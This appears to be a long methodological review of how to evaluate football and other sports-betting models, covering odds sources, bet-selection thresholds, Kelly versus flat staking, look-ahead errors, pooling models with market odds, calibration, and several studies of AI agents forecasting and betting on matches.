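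Column names in odds files don't always show when the odds were collected. Many football studies use files from the website Football-Data, whose notes appear in Baselight's *laisassini soccer bet all euro data from 1993 to 2023*. According to these notes, Football-Data collects weekend odds on Friday afternoons and midweek odds on Tuesday afternoons, and puts closing odds in separate columns marked with a "C". The unmarked columns therefore contain the Friday and Tuesday odds, which are neither opening nor closing odds. A simulation that places bets at Friday's prices should not use forecasts based on Saturday's team news.

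Archived odds can also leave out costs. OddsPortal excludes surcharges, according to *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024), and its odds may differ from those shown to bettors in a particular country. If a bookmaker took 5% off every payout, quoted odds of 2.00 would be worth 1.90, a reduction large enough to eliminate most of the profits reported in this literature.

### Choosing which bets to place

Most simulations bet only when the model disagrees with the bookmaker by some minimum amount. Constantinou uses the gap between the model's probability and the implied probability. If the model gives an outcome 51% and the odds are 2, the gap is one percentage point. The expected return on that bet is 2%, because for a model probability p, odds o and an implied probability q = 1/o,

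expected return = p × o − 1 = (p − q) / q

The same gap therefore gives a higher expected return on a longshot. A five-point gap gives an expected return of 25% when the implied probability is 0.20, but 10% at 0.50 and about 7% at 0.70.

A threshold on the gap between the model's probability and the bookmaker's requires a much higher expected return from longshots than from favourites. A threshold on expected return removes that difference, but it allows bets on longshots when the gap is smaller. For an expected return of 10%, the model's probability must be seven points above the bookmaker's at an implied probability of 0.70, but only two points above at 0.20. If the model's probabilities are often wrong by two or three points, this rule will select many longshots because of those errors alone, and random bettors lose most on longshots.

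A threshold on the gap gives some protection but rules out nearly all extreme longshots. At odds of 25, which imply a 4% chance, a five-point gap requires the model to estimate a chance of at least 9%. Neither rule is right for every model. Reporting the results under both would show whether the profit depends on the choice.

Kaunitz and colleagues set a threshold on the gap in probability: the best price had to imply a probability at least five points below the one implied by the average price. The best price therefore had to be above 1.54 for a favourite at average odds of 1.43, which is 8% higher, and above 4.24 for a draw at 3.50, which is 21% higher. Only 2.1% of the selected bets were on draws, and the average odds were 2.30, compared with 3.10 for randomly chosen bets. A threshold on expected return would have picked a different set of bets from the same prices.

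The evaluator should measure the gap from the implied probability, with the margin still in it, because that is the break-even point.

A simulation also needs a rule for matches with several value bets. If a model gives the away team a low chance of winning, both the home win and the draw may be value bets. These bets are connected, since both lose if the away team wins. Kaunitz and colleagues allowed one bet per match.

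Simulated profits are often inflated because an evaluator tries many thresholds and reports the best. Constantinou found that the best threshold varied so much between seasons that nobody could be expected to predict it, and called the profits from using each season's best threshold unrealistic. Kaunitz and colleagues chose five points after trying values from one to ten, apparently on the same historical matches, so their 3.5% return may be slightly too high. Their later tests don't have this problem.

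Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) handled this better in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*. They split their matches into two sets, tuned every setting on the first, and simulated bets on the second without changing the settings.

### Flat, fixed-payout and Kelly stakes

With flat stakes, the bettor puts one unit on every bet. With fixed-payout stakes, the bettor stakes 1/o, so every winning bet pays back exactly one unit and more money goes on favourites than on outsiders.

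Kelly stakes also depend on the model's probability. The rule comes from a 1956 paper by John Kelly and gives the share of the bankroll to stake:

f = (p × o − 1) / (o − 1)

A winning bet multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f × (o − 1), and a losing one multiplies it by 1 − f. Kelly's rule picks the share that maximises the expected logarithm of this multiplier,

p × ln(1 + f × (o − 1)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

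and setting the derivative to zero gives the formula above. If p is right, no other rule makes the bankroll grow faster in the long run. The formula can also be written as (p − q) / (1 − q), or the gap divided by the implied chance of losing.

Here are the stakes for two bets with a five-point gap:

| | Longshot | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 5.00 | 1.43 |
| Implied probability | 20% | 70% |
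| Model's probability | 25% | 75% |
| Expected return | 25% | 7.1% |
| Flat stake | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Fixed-payout stake | 0.20 units | 0.70 units |
| Kelly stake | 6.3% of bankroll | 16.7% of bankroll |

The Kelly stake is larger on the favourite because the favourite loses less often, even though its expected return is lower. Flat stakes give the longshot much more weight in the final yield than the other two rules do.

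*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct connection between Kelly betting and log loss in a market with no margin. If a bettor divides the whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to the model's probabilities, the logarithm of the bankroll grows on average by the market's log loss minus the model's. A margin lowers this growth by ln(1 + margin). At the Arsenal match's margin of 4.04%, the model would need to beat the market's log loss by about 0.040 to keep the bankroll level. A bettor who bets selectively and keeps the rest of the bankroll in cash needs a smaller advantage.

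#### What happens when the model overestimates

Suppose the odds are 2.50 and the true chance of winning is 42%, so each bet has an expected return of 5%. The model overestimates the chance at 50%. This error doesn't change flat or fixed-payout stakes, but it raises the Kelly stake from 3.3% of the bankroll to 16.7%.

The table shows the results of 100 such bets, one after another, if exactly 42 of them win.

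| Staking rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Flat stakes | profit of 5 units on 100 staked |
| Fixed-payout stakes | profit of 2 units on 40 staked |
| Kelly, using the true 42% | bankroll up 8.6% |
| Kelly, using the model's 50% | bankroll down 70% |
| Half the Kelly stake, using 50% | bankroll down 10% |
| A quarter of the Kelly stake, using 50% | bankroll up 8.1% |

These are all good bets, and a bettor using flat stakes makes money on them, but the Kelly bettor loses most of the bankroll by staking too much on each.

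Overestimates can also lower returns when stakes don't depend on earlier results. Suppose two bets are offered at odds of 2.50. The first has a 42% chance of winning, which the model estimates correctly. The second has a 38% chance, but the model estimates 50%. The expected returns are 5% and −5%, so flat and fixed-payout stakes break even on average. Kelly's rule stakes five times as much on the second bet, so the expected yield is −3.3%. The largest Kelly stakes tend to go on the bets where the model and the bookmaker disagree most, including those where the model is badly wrong.

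Many bettors therefore stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Uhrín and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 32,000 football matches, using the same forecasts and the bookmaker Pinnacle's opening odds. They ran each staking rule 1,000 times, shuffling the matches and dropping a tenth of them each time. With full Kelly stakes, the bankroll fell below 0.01% of its starting value in every run, which the study counted as ruin. With fractional Kelly stakes, the median bankroll grew tenfold and no run ended in ruin.

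Full Kelly did much better on the 2,700 Korean horse races, where the model was more accurate than the betting public. The median bankroll roughly quadrupled, and only 0.6% of runs ended in ruin. But the shuffled runs reuse the same matches, so they mostly measure how risky each rule was on those results and are weak evidence that the profits would recur.

"Kelly" also refers to different staking rules in different papers. Wheatcroft (2020), in *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics*, dropped the bankroll and scaled the stakes to average one unit, so that the profit could be compared with that from flat stakes. Halving every stake in that version halves the profit and leaves the yield unchanged, whereas in a simulation with a running bankroll it can determine whether the bankroll grows or is lost.

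Grady and colleagues had AI models build forecasting systems and bet from a running bankroll through the 2023/24 Premier League season at closing odds. Five attempts by GPT-5.4 finished between 34.1% above the starting bankroll and 32.9% below it. These figures, which the paper calls return on investment, are changes in the bankroll and can't be compared with yields. In seven of the 25 runs across all models, the AI wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it to place a bet.

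Simultaneous matches are another complication. If six favourites like the one in the table played at the same time, Kelly stakes of 16.7% on each would use the entire bankroll. Simulating the matches one after another would wrongly let the bettor reinvest money that was still tied up in other bets.

#### An in-play test of two staking rules

In *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, Clegg, Song and Cartlidge simulated the same bets with fixed-payout and Kelly stakes. They forecast 280 Premier League matches from the 2024/25 season at every minute of play. At each minute, they backed every outcome with a positive expected return at the odds on Betfair Exchange, where customers bet against one another. They deducted Betfair's 2% commission from net winnings on each match and reset the bankroll before every bet.

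One model estimated the teams' strengths from earlier results. Its 36,969 bets made 1.0% with fixed-payout stakes and lost 1.9% with Kelly stakes. A second version took the teams' strengths from Betfair's prices at kick-off. Its 37,467 bets made 1.4% with fixed-payout stakes and 1.0% with Kelly stakes.

Fixed-payout stakes did better than Kelly stakes for all five models in the simulation. Overconfidence could explain this, since all five models had calibration slopes below 1. The agreement among models isn't strong evidence, though, because the simulated bets were on the same matches.

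The number of bets makes the results look more certain than they are. There were about 130 bets per match, and one late goal could settle dozens of them the same way. When Clegg and colleagues resampled whole matches, the 95% interval for the second version ran from −3.6% to 6.2% with fixed-payout stakes, and from −3.8% to 5.9% with Kelly stakes. Removing the six most profitable matches was enough to turn the fixed-payout profit into a loss, and removing the top two was enough for Kelly stakes.

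The profits came from periods when the home team was behind. Most of the money in those periods was on the away team. The season had the second-highest number of away wins in Premier League history, so the same bets might well have lost in another year. It's also unclear whether a bettor could have got these odds, because they were the last traded prices and Betfair suspends betting after a goal.

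### Keeping later information out

A look-ahead error occurs when a simulation uses information that nobody had at the time of the bet. The simplest kind comes from the layout of the data. Football-Data's files list a match's shots and corners in the same row as its odds, although nobody knows those figures until the match is over. Wheatcroft deliberately used them to forecast the same match and got highly informative forecasts, so using them by accident will make a model look much better than it is.

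Wheatcroft's actual betting forecasts used ratings built from earlier matches. Wheatcroft chose the settings for these ratings at the start of each season, using only data from previous seasons, and kept them fixed until the next season.

The AI models in *KellyBench* often failed to take such care. Grady and colleagues found that in seven of the 25 runs, results the AI was supposed to predict had leaked into its backtest or forecasts. Most of the models ran some kind of backtest before the season and often found a profit, but they did worse once the betting started.

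Other look-ahead errors are harder to spot. Constantinou's team ratings used only past results, but the part of the model that turned ratings into probabilities was trained on every season with the necessary data, leaving out only the match being forecast. A forecast for 2010 could therefore draw on matches from 2018. Constantinou argued that this does no harm because relationships such as that between shots on target and goals stay the same over time. In support, the paper reports similar accuracy for the three seasons from 2006/07 to 2008/09, which were not used to train this part of the model.

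That is reasonable evidence that the accuracy figures are sound. It doesn't show that a bettor could have earned the profits, because the forecasts for those three seasons relied on matches played later. Constantinou acknowledges that the results only approximate how the model would have done in the past.

Clegg and colleagues found an error of this kind in an earlier study by Leriou and Ntzoufras (2025), which modelled the time between goals. A shape parameter above 1 in the model meant that a goal became more likely the longer a team had waited for one. The earlier study reported values of 0.94 for teams that were leading, 1.04 for level teams and 1.73 for teams that were behind. Clegg and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by labelling each wait with the score after the goal that ended it. When they used the score during the wait, the values were 1.18, 1.17 and 1.15.

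They confirmed the problem by simulating 1,236 matches in which the score had no effect on scoring. The faulty labels still produced values of 0.95, 1.07 and 1.84. Evaluators can check their own code the same way, because an effect that appears in data simulated without it must come from the code.

In-play data also raise a timing problem. If a team scores in the 30th minute, the forecast for that minute may include the goal while the last traded price does not. The model would then seem to beat a price that was no longer available. When comparing accuracy, Clegg and colleagues used the price from two minutes later, by which time the market had reacted to 99% of goals.

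AI models may also have memorized results from their training data. During one *KellyBench* run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but that it had to rely on its statistical model. People who build models face a milder version of this problem. The 2023/24 season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and fewer draws than usual. An analyst who knows this could choose a model that predicts fewer draws without looking up a single score. The surest protection is to record the forecasts before the matches.

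### Four AI agents at the 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok on all 104 matches of the tournament. About 24 hours before each kick-off, each agent searched the web, gave 1X2 probabilities and decided whether to place a virtual bet of up to $100.

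All four gave the highest probability to the same outcome in 92% of matches. The last row of the table is for a flat $100 bet on the market favourite in every match.

| | Correct picks | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Yield | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.4% | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 55 | $1,471 | $118 | 8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini | 65.4% | 103 | $8,660 | $322 | 3.7% | 14% |
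| Grok | 68.3% | 104 | $6,305 | $650 | 10.3% | 5% |
| Market favourite | 68.3% | 104 | $10,400 | $1,041 | 10.0% | 0% |

The agents made similar forecasts but bet differently. Claude often bet on an outcome other than the market favourite, and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and staked more when it was more confident. Gemini staked an average of $84, close to the limit.

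Backing every favourite earned more money than any of the agents did, partly because the stakes were larger, but its yield was slightly lower than Grok's. The paper also finds that agents did worse the more they bet against the market. This is true of their profits in dollars but not of their yields, as ChatGPT had a higher yield than Gemini despite betting against the favourite more often.

Favourites also won more often in this tournament than the market implied. Those with a market probability near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78% of the time. Almost any strategy of backing favourites would have made money, while a bettor looking for value in outsiders would have struggled. At Claude's average stake of about $21, only three more winners at odds of 5 would have turned its loss into a profit.

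The odds used to settle the bets add further doubt. They were opening prices, mostly from one bookmaker, so the agents may have seen newer prices when they searched the web the day before a match.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) covers the same 104 matches, with AI forecasts made two hours before kick-off and closing odds from several bookmakers. Gemini was closest to the market, with a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498 for closing odds, but no model's lead was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Ding and colleagues' test, Gemini had the worst Brier score of the four agents. The set-ups differed, but the reversal is a good reason not to rank AI models on one tournament.

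The two studies also differ on how often the market favourite won. Ding and colleagues report 71 matches, while *LLM-SoccerArena* reports 66. Changes in the odds could explain some of the difference, as could the treatment of knockout matches decided in extra time, which count as draws for 1X2 bets. If five winning $100 bets at odds of 1.60 should have been counted as losses, the profit from backing favourites would fall by $800, from $1,041 to $241.

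The 104 matches show that agents with similar forecasts can bet very differently, but they are too few to show that Grok is a better bettor than Claude or that favourites will be good value at the next World Cup.

### What a reported simulation must state

Readers can't judge a simulated profit without the following details:

- where the odds came from, when the source recorded them, and whether they were average odds, maximum odds or one bookmaker's prices
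- when the model made each forecast, and the latest information it used
- any commission, tax or surcharge deducted from the winnings
- the exact selection rule, including whether the threshold applies to the probability gap or the expected return
- how many thresholds and model versions the evaluator tried, and which matches they used to choose between them
- the number of matches as well as the number of bets, and whether one match could have several bets
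- the formula for the stakes, the fraction of Kelly if there is one, and whether the bankroll carries over from bet to bet
- how the simulation handles matches played at the same time
- total stakes and total profit, with refunded bets counted in a stated way, and whether "return" means yield or growth of the bankroll
- the yield from random bets, and from backing every favourite, at the same odds
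- how much of the profit remains without the few most profitable matches

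## Why an accurate model can lose money

A football model can score well on accuracy and still lose money for three reasons. Its advantage over the odds may be smaller than the bookmaker's margin. Its forecasts may contain nothing that the odds don't already reflect, so that its apparent value bets are mostly its own errors. Or its probabilities may be miscalibrated, which makes losing bets look profitable. Better odds can overcome the margin, and recalibration can fix probabilities that are too extreme, but neither helps a model whose forecasts add no information to the odds.

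### The margin as a hurdle

Someone who always backs the favourite picks as many winners as the market does, but usually still loses money. *Wages of wins* (Zimmermann, 2017) and the longer *Learning predictive models for match outcomes in US sports* report simulated $100 bets on American sports in the 2015/16 season. In the NBA (basketball), favourites won 71.2% of the matches that had a favourite, but backing them all lost $2,374, or about 2% of the stakes. In the NFL (American football), favourites won 64.4%, and backing them all lost $1,216.

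A model with exactly the market's probabilities would find no value bets, because the margin makes every implied probability higher than the market probability. At the Arsenal match's margin, someone who bets on every outcome would need a log loss about 0.040 lower than the market's to break even. In Pitcan's test seasons, the market's log loss was 0.123 lower than that of the base rate, which ignores the teams, so the bettor would need about a third of that improvement over the market.

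A model can do much better than random betting and still lose money. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches through Distributions* (2025), one strategy returned 4.8 percentage points more than random betting but lost 0.8%. A second strategy using the same model returned 6.7 points more than random betting and made a profit of 1.1%.

Making a profit is much harder in Japanese horse racing, where the organiser keeps about 20% of the money bet. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 AI models on 324 races from early 2024 without showing them the odds. All 29 lost money on average. Betting the same amount on GPT-6 Astra's top pick in each race lost 7.8%, compared with 19.4% for backing the market favourite. Without the 20% deduction, every payout would have been a quarter higher and GPT-6 Astra's picks would have made a profit of about 15%, though luck could account for much of that over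 324 races.

The same calculation works in football. The evaluator settles every simulated bet at margin-free odds, which are one divided by the market probability. If the bets make a clear profit at these odds and a loss at the real ones, the margin is causing the loss. If they only break even at margin-free odds, lower margins would reduce the loss but never produce a profit. For bets on longshots, the evaluator should try more than one way of removing the margin.

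A loss much larger than the margin doesn't prove that a model's picks were worse than random, because the loss is a share of the bankroll and the margin applies to the total amount staked. Grady and colleagues used odds with a margin of 5.3%, and their AI models typically lost more than 10% of their bankroll. At the same margin, a random bettor who places bets totaling twice the bankroll loses about 10% of it on average.

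### Correct picks at poor prices

The share of correct picks is an especially poor guide to profit because a winner at odds of 1.20 counts the same as a winner at 4.00. Zimmermann simulated betting $100 on the model's predicted winner in every match, whatever the odds. The table compares pairs of models with nearly the same number of correct picks. "Even" matches are those in which the bookmakers named no favourite.

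| Competition and model | Correct favourites | Correct underdogs | Correct even matches | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College basketball, Pomeroy formula | 43 | 0 | 4 | 47 | −$231 |
| College basketball, naive Bayes | 39 | 5 | 2 | 46 | +$294 |
| NFL, simple rating system | 111 | 18 | 14 | 143 | loss |
| NFL, neural network | 98 | 29 | 15 | 142 | profit |

The college figures cover the 67 matches of the 2016 post-season tournament, and the NFL figures cover the regular season. In both pairs, the model with one more correct prediction lost money because it picked fewer winning underdogs. A more accurate model can therefore be less profitable, but the results don't show that naive Bayes is a better way to bet, because five upsets were enough to make the difference in the college tournament.

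The NBA results are harder to trust. The Pomeroy formula and naive Bayes each predicted 796 regular-season matches correctly, but in the 109 evenly priced matches the formula was right only 12 times, while naive Bayes was right 48 times. Tossing a coin would give about 54. If the formula really were wrong in 89% of evenly priced matches, betting against it would be very profitable, so an error in the data or the counting is more likely.

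Zimmermann then bet real money with the naive Bayes model. In the 2016/17 NFL season, the bets had made about €2,000 after 60 matches, with 68% of picks correct and 17 winning underdogs. By the planned stopping point, around the start of November, the profit had fallen to about €850. Zimmermann then lost all of it in nine days of betting on the NBA, and the following NFL season began with heavy losses. Zimmermann had chosen when to start and stop from the ups and downs of the previous season's simulated winnings, but those ups and downs are mostly luck.

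### Betting on the model's own errors

Suppose a model gives a home win a probability of 50%, the market probability is 45.5%, and the odds are 2.10. The odds imply a probability of 47.6%, so according to the model this is a value bet with an expected return of 5%. If the market probability is correct, the expected return is 0.455 × 2.10 − 1, a loss of about 4.5%.

The true chance may also lie somewhere between the two. Write m for the market probability, s for the model's probability and q for the implied probability. Let λ be how far the true chance lies along the way from m to s. The bet breaks even when

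λ = (q − m) / (s − m)

In this case λ is 0.0212 / 0.045, or about 47%.

| Distance from market to model | True chance | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the market is right) | 45.5% | −4.5% |
| 20% | 46.4% | −2.6% |
| 47% | 47.6% | 0% |
| 50% | 47.8% | +0.3% |
| 100% (the model is right) | 50.0% | +5.0% |

This standard is hard to meet. If the model and the market were equally accurate and made independent errors, the true probability would on average lie about halfway between their estimates, and the bet would make only 0.3%. Most football models are less accurate than the market, and they use many of the same past results, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of the market's.

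Choosing bets by the size of the disagreement makes the problem worse. Suppose there are many matches like this one, in which the market is right and the true chance is always 45.5%. The model's estimates are correct on average but vary around the true chance with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The bettor bets only when the estimate is above 47.6%, which is in about 30% of the matches. In those matches the average estimate is 50.2%, which gives an apparent return of 5.3%, but the actual expected return is still −4.5%.

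A stricter threshold raises the apparent return but doesn't change the actual expected return. If the estimate has to be at least five percentage points above the implied probability, the bettor bets on about 4% of the matches. For those bets, the average estimate is 54.2% and the apparent return is 13.9%.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which credits the idea to papers from 1984 and 2006, gives an example. Suppose a change has a true effect of −1, and measurements of it have a standard deviation of 1. If people accept the change only when its measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements average about +0.5.

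Plotting the yield against the betting threshold can show whether a model has this problem. In the example, a bet breaks even at a λ of 47% when the model and the market differ by 4.5 points, but at 21% when they differ by 10 points. If the model has useful information, the yield should therefore tend to rise with the threshold. If the yield stays near the random bettor's loss at every threshold, the model's disagreements with the market are probably noise. High thresholds leave few bets, though, so a rise at the far end of the plot can easily be luck.

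### A test for information the odds lack

A better test uses every match, including those without a bet. It combines the model and the market in a logarithmic pool and finds the weight that gives the best forecasts. For each outcome i, the pooled probability is

P_i = m_i^(1 − w) × s_i^w / Σ_j [m_j^(1 − w) × s_j^w]

where m and s are the market's and the model's probabilities, w is the weight on the model, and the sum over all outcomes j makes the probabilities add up to one. A weight of 0 gives the market's forecast and a weight of 1 gives the model's.

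The weight works much like λ. In a market with two outcomes, the pool is a weighted average of the log-odds, and the bet at 2.10 breaks even when the weight is about 0.47.

Suppose the market probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are 45.5%, 27% and 27.5%, the model's are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the model's fitted weight is 0.2. Raising each market probability to the power 0.8 and multiplying it by the model's probability to the power 0.2 gives 0.4637, 0.2659 and 0.2698. Dividing by their sum, 0.9994, gives a pooled home-win probability of 46.4%. The model has improved the forecast, but a bet on the home win at odds of 2.10 still loses 2.6% on average.

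To fit the weight w, the evaluator tries values between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss on matches the model was not trained on. If the model had trained on those matches, it would get too much weight. The evaluator then checks the pool on later matches.

*Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* had already blended the two sources in 2018 to improve forecasts. Pitcan instead used the blending weight to measure how much a model adds to the odds, and argued that football studies should report that weight as their main result.

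#### Pitcan's study of Serie A

Pitcan's data cover all 7,220 Serie A matches from 2007/08 to 2025/26. The forecasts come from a Dixon–Coles model, a standard type that rates each team's attack and defence, estimates how many goals each side should score, and adjusts the chances of low scores such as 0–0 and 1–1. A result's weight halves every 347 days, so recent matches count for more.

Pitcan refitted the model every two weeks using only earlier matches. Pitcan used the six seasons from 2013/14 to 2018/19 (2,280 matches) to choose the settings and fit the pool, then scored the forecasts once on 2,660 matches from the next seven seasons.

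| | Model | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks | 53.4% | 54.8% |
| RPS | 0.1972 | 0.1905 |
| Log loss | 0.9858 | 0.9620 |
| Calibration slope for home wins | 0.995 | 1.103 |
| Fitted weight in the pool | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The model's share of correct picks is only 1.4 percentage points below the market's, but its fitted weight is zero. Log loss rose steadily as Pitcan increased the weight on the model, both in the matches used for fitting and in the test matches. Fitting the weight on the test matches would therefore also have given zero.

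Goals are rare, so the model might have failed because past scores are a noisy measure of how well teams played. Pitcan therefore fitted the same kind of model to shots on target and converted the expected shots into goals at a rate of about 0.31 goals per shot. Alone, this version had an RPS of 0.2001, slightly worse than the goals model. When the two were pooled, it received a weight of 0.35, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. When pooled with the closing odds, the shots model received zero weight, as did the two models together, because the odds already reflected the information in both models.

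Pitcan also tried negative weights, which move the forecast away from the model's. The best weight was −0.225, but it lowered log loss on the test matches by only 0.0006, with a 95% interval from −0.0011 to 0.0023. The model's forecasts were less extreme than the market's, so a negative weight makes the market's probabilities more extreme. That would help if those probabilities were slightly too moderate, as the market's calibration slope of 1.103 suggests. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also found slopes above 1 in sports prediction markets shortly before contracts expired.

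The negative weight shows a weakness of the test, because a pool can both combine information and correct calibration errors. An evaluator should recalibrate both forecasts on earlier matches before fitting the weight.

#### How far the Serie A result goes

Pitcan compared the model with closing odds, so late team news accounts for some of the gap in accuracy. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (2025), a study of Japanese horse racing from 2004 to 2023, notes that informed bettors have a reason to wait until just before betting closes. If football bettors also wait, closing odds are the hardest odds for a model to add information to.

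Someone betting on Friday needs to know whether the model adds information to Friday's odds. If the model reflects information that reaches the odds only later, it could have a positive weight when pooled with Friday's odds but zero weight when pooled with the closing odds. The evaluator should therefore fit the pool with the odds from the time of the bet. Pitcan didn't do this or simulate any bets, so the study doesn't show how much the model would have lost.

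The result also covers only one league and two fairly simple models. Neither model used injuries, transfers or the quality of individual scoring chances, and Pitcan thinks private information about players is the most likely source of an advantage. A model could have a weight of zero over all matches and still give useful forecasts for some groups, such as matches involving newly promoted teams. Anyone who looks for such groups will probably find a few by chance and would need to test them on new matches.

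An independent audit of Pitcan's code showed that a one-line error could have reversed the finding. When the auditors deliberately added a line that let the model use results it should not have had, its RPS improved by 0.0123, nearly twice its deficit to the market, and it appeared to beat the closing odds. An evaluator who finds a large positive weight should check for this kind of error first.

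#### Accuracy borrowed from the odds

The pooling test is most important for models that use odds as an input. In a 2018 study, Pitcan gave bookmakers' odds to the models, then compared their 53.0% accuracy favourably with the market's 55.3%. In the 2026 paper, Pitcan points out that those models had started with the market's forecast and made it less accurate.

*A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* measures how much accuracy a model gains from betting odds. The log loss of its pre-match forecasts improved from 0.9985 with team strength estimated from past results to 0.9747 with team strength taken from Betfair Exchange odds. A simple goals model fitted to the same odds scored 0.9744, and the odds themselves scored 0.9755. The authors attribute the two models' small leads over Betfair to chance.

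AI models can make forecasts close to the market's without copying a particular set of odds. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), AI models picked the right 1X2 outcome in 63.9% of World Cup matches, while choosing the team favoured by the handicap line was right in 64.4%. Only Claude beat the handicap line, by two matches. When Xie and colleagues showed AI models the odds before a horse race, every model they tested moved its forecast to the market's. Forecasts this close to the market's can be very accurate and still give a bettor no reason to think the odds are wrong.

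### How overconfidence creates false value bets

A model can contain useful information but produce poorly calibrated probabilities. Shams (2025), in *Accuracy Without Profit*, tested three machine-learning models on Premier League matches from 2006 to 2021 and found that teams given a 60% chance won only 49% of the time. A bettor relying on a 60% forecast would expect to profit at any odds above 1.67, but if the true chance is 49%, bets at odds below 2.04 lose money on average.

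Shams started with $10,000 and compared flat stakes with Kelly stakes. The bankroll grew to $11,611 with flat stakes but fell to $9,206 with Kelly stakes, which get larger when the model overestimates a bet's chance of winning.

If errors like these are stable, the evaluator can correct them with a calibration curve or regression fitted on earlier matches, then repeat the simulation on later ones. The correction removes false value bets on teams that the model overrates. It can also reveal real value bets on outsiders, because an overconfident model usually underestimates their chances. If the corrected model still loses about as much as random betting, poor calibration wasn't the main cause of the losses.

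#### Good calibration overall, poor calibration on the bets

A model can be perfectly calibrated over all matches and still overestimate the probability of every outcome it selects as a bet. Suppose a sport has no draws. In half of the matches the home team has a 55% chance of winning, and in the other half it has a 45% chance. A model that can't distinguish between the two kinds of match gives every home team a 50% chance. Home teams win half of all matches, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

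The market odds reflect the difference between the teams, at 1.75 on the stronger and 2.14 on the weaker. Under the model, a bet at 1.75 has no value, but a bet at 2.14 has an expected return of 7%. A bettor using the model therefore backs the weaker team in every match. Those teams win 45% of the time, so the bets lose 3.7% on average.

This model loses money because the odds contain information that it lacks. Recalibrating it would change nothing, since its forecasts are already correct on average. An evaluator who looked only at the selected bets would see forecasts of 50% against a win rate of 45% and might wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident.

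Xie and colleagues compared nine AI models that forecast races both by writing a prediction program and by judging each race directly. With both methods, all nine overestimated how often their Kelly bets would win. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside betting, in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data but none of the benefit it predicts from its recommended choice is real.

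### Choosing a model by its calibration

Models that pick the same winners can lead to different bets because they assign different probabilities. Calibration helps show which model's probabilities are right, which is a reason to choose between models by calibration rather than by the number of correct picks.

Walsh and Joshi (2024) tested this idea on the NBA in *Machine learning for sports betting*. They trained models on several seasons, simulated bets on one season at published odds, and compared the results of choosing models by accuracy with those of choosing them by calibration.

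| Models chosen by | Average return | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | +34.69% | +36.93% |
| Accuracy | −35.17% | +5.56% |

Walsh and Joshi concluded that bettors should choose models by calibration. The direction of the result is plausible, but the figures are too extreme to accept as typical yields. Bookmakers commonly offer odds of about 1.91 on both sides of an even NBA match, and random bets at those odds lose about 4.5%. To lose 35%, a bettor would have to win only 34% of such bets. Betting against the accurate models' picks would then have won 66% of the time and made a 26% profit.

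A small number of bets, long odds or a running bankroll would explain the figures more easily. The abstract doesn't give the number of bets, and a 35% yield would be extraordinary over 1,000 bets but could easily be luck over 30. Shams describes the study as using staking methods such as Kelly's. If so, the returns may partly reflect the size of the bets placed on each model's forecasts.

Readers should consult *Corrigendum to "Machine learning for sports betting"* (Walsh and Joshi, March 2025) before relying on the exact numbers. Some later accounts misstate the results. For example, *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues, 2024) describes the calibrated models' average returns as "69.86% higher", but the two averages differ by 69.86 percentage points, and one of them is a loss.

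#### Whether later results agree

In a football study, Shams trained each model on earlier seasons and tested it on the next. The study cites Walsh and Joshi and reaches a similar conclusion, but it isn't a replication because Shams didn't choose models by calibration.

| Model | Correct picks | Brier score | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 51.07% | 0.638 | +0.29% |
| LightGBM | 51.79% | 0.609 | −1.10% |
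| Random forest | 52.83% | 0.586 | −2.01% |

The random forest was the most accurate model but lost the most money, which Shams calls an accuracy paradox. It also had the best Brier score, so in this test better probabilities went with lower profits too. Judging from the profits and yields, each model placed about 5,500 bets of $100, and a 2.3-point difference in yield could well be luck over that many bets.

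Shams also reports that two of the models differed significantly from the bookmakers' odds and concludes that they had learned patterns of their own. But Shams used the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares forecasting errors, so a significant difference can mean that the odds were more accurate. XGBoost's Brier score of 0.638 makes this likely. In Pitcan's Serie A data, the market scored 0.572 and a base-rate forecast, which ignores the teams, scored 0.657. XGBoost's score is much closer to the base rate's than to the market's. A pooling test would have shown whether the models added information to the odds.

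Ding and colleagues made a smaller comparison using the 2026 World Cup. Gemini had the lowest expected calibration error on its top picks, at 0.068, but a yield of only 3.7%. Grok and ChatGPT had errors of 0.097 and 0.111 and yields of 10.3% and 8.0%. Claude had the highest error, 0.116, and lost 18.1%. With only 104 matches, chance alone can produce calibration errors of this size, so the ranking is weak evidence for or against a link between calibration and profit.

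Pitcan's results are the strongest reason not to choose a model by calibration alone. The Serie A model had a better calibration slope for home wins than the market, but added nothing to the market's forecasts. The base rate, which gives every match the same probabilities, had a lower expected calibration error than both the model and the market on home wins and away wins, so choosing by that measure would have favoured it.

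Walsh and Joshi's advice makes most sense for models that distinguish between matches about equally well. Log loss is safer for choosing between models that differ more in this ability, because it penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts. To make a profit, the chosen model must still contain information that the odds don't already reflect.

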